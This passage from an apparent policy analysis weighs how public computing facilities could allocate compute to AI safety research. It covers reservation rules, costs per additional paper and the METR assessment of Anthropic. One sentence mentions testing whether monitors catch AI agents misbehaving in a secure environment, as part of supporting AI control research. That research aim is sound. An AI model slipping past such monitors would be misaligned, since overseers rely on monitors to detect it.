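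The strict rule can also exclude too much. A company is more likely to adopt a safety method that improves its product, and a method must be adopted to protect anyone. An interpretability tool that helps engineers find bugs may speed up capabilities research slightly while making deception much easier to detect. A funder that counted the tool as pure capabilities research would be less likely to support it. How much a method advances safety and capabilities matters more than whether it advances capabilities at all.

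Dean and Larsen concede that they can't give a sharp definition and that there are many edge cases. As one safeguard, they want companies to publish descriptions of about 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute each uses. A public cluster with a safety reservation could do the same every few months, so that outsiders could judge whether the projects belonged in the reservation. Relabelling capabilities work as safety work would become riskier, because applicants couldn't know in advance which projects would be published.

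### Whether the share is the right target

Safety research can take up a larger share of research compute without growing. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has agreed to slow down, capabilities work falls from 66% of all compute to 20%, and more than half of the compute goes to serving customers. If safety research stayed at 4% of all compute, its share of research compute would rise from 6% to 17%. The slowdown could still help, because researchers would have more time before the next model arrived.

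The time available for safety research may matter more than its ratio to capabilities research. AP (2026) reports an independent finding that Anthropic develops its AI systems about twice as fast as it did a year ago. If safety researchers must complete a fixed amount of work before a particular system is ready, doubling the speed of development halves the time they have, so they need to do twice as much each year. An allocation that raised safety research by 10% would provide a tenth of that increase.

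Some safety problems, however, may not require a fixed amount of work. A single good idea can solve a problem that hundreds of papers did not, and a funder can't know in advance what such an idea will cost. The number of different approaches therefore matters as well as the total amount of work, which is one reason to include researchers from outside the companies.

Supporters of public compute can reply that independent research matters out of proportion to its size, partly because it subjects companies to outside scrutiny. The finding that AP reported came from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, a small organisation, examined evidence from inside a company with a vastly larger budget. METR published its main conclusions freely and could state whether they depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed.

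But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers cannot check whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR needed access, people able to judge what they saw, and an agreement about what it could publish, and more GPU-hours would not have helped. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access to internal systems as its own risk teams have.

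Studies that need little compute can also improve methods. Chanin's study of sparse autoencoder benchmarks used at most a few thousand GPU-hours and found that two of the standard tests rewarded shorter training. If ten larger projects avoid choosing the wrong method as a result, they could save more compute than the study used. Public facilities are well suited to studies like this because a company has little reason to pay to check a test that its competitors also use.

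Standards offer another route. Suppose that the reserved tenth of Isambard-AI, at $12 million a year, had a one-in-twenty chance of producing a test so useful that OpenAI and Anthropic moved 1% of their R&D compute to safety. The expected shift would be

0.05 × $450 million = $22.5 million,

nearly twice the cost of the allocation. The probability is invented, and at one in a hundred the expected shift would be only $4.5 million. Influence of this kind is a good reason to fund some independent work, but it is a weak basis for claiming that any particular programme will pay for itself.

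### Comparing the allocation rules

Open competition is the easiest rule to run, but it does the least to change the balance. If safety projects win 8% of the hours, about the same as their share of conference papers, both fields grow in proportion and safety's share of research stays the same. That share may fall, since capabilities projects can often use more compute. The rule's advantage is that applicants gain nothing by calling a project safety research.

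A fixed percentage protects safety research from changes in a funder's priorities, as the genome ethics set-aside has protected ethics research for more than 30 years. But it gives safety researchers more computing time only if it exceeds the share they would have won in open competition. If they would have won 8% of a machine's hours, a 5% reservation adds nothing and might become an excuse to give them less. A 10% reservation adds only two percentage points if those applicants have to leave the general queue, so a fifth of the reserved hours are additional.

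The rule works better if safety researchers may still compete for the rest of the machine. With 10% reserved and 8% of the remaining hours won in competition, safety would get

10% + 0.08 × 90% = 17.2%.

This assumes there are enough good safety projects to use twice as many hours. If not, reviewers will either leave part of the reservation empty or accept weaker and more doubtful projects. A facility could start with a small reservation and expand it only when good projects fill it.

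A subject-specific facility needs much less policing because its tool has a narrower use. Interpretability made up 28% of safety papers in the three-conference count. If the mix was the same in 2026, about 280 of that year's 999 safety papers were on interpretability. A facility for studying the inside of models would have to increase interpretability papers by about 80% to lift safety's overall share to 10% on its own. A 30% increase, the invented figure used earlier for such a facility, would lift the share to 9.0%.

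Such a facility would be cheap to run. The 25 chips needed for a shared copy of a trillion-parameter model would cost about $550,000 a year at $2.50 per GPU-hour, so ten such models would cost $5.5 million a year, plus the engineers' salaries. But interpretability is already the most popular safety subject at these conferences. Control research, which has hardly any papers there, might gain more from a facility where researchers could run AI agents in a secure environment and test whether monitors catch them misbehaving.

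Funding a project costs more when compute is bundled with salaries and mentoring, but the bundle removes more of the obstacles. The Alignment Project offers this kind of support, and its 60 winners include economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists, some of whom would have had little use for GPU-hours alone. Its average grant is worth about $600,000 at $1.35 to the pound. If each grant leads to three papers and half of them are additional, each additional paper costs about $400,000, and the 221 needed to reach 10% cost about $90 million.

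Funding compute alone appears much cheaper, partly because another funder pays the salaries. A 10,000-GPU-hour project costs $25,000, so even if only a quarter of the supported papers are additional, each additional paper costs $100,000. Scale is the greater problem. At 25% additionality, the facility has to support 884 projects to get 221 additional papers, nearly as many as all the safety papers accepted in 2026. At 10%, it has to support 2,210 projects, and there are probably too few safety researchers to propose that many.

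Bundled grants can get past this limit because they pay for new people, but the number of available mentors is another limit. If an experienced safety researcher can guide two newcomers at a time, and each newcomer writes one paper a year, 221 additional papers require about 110 mentors. Those mentors will write less while they teach, so paper counts could be disappointing in the programme's first years.
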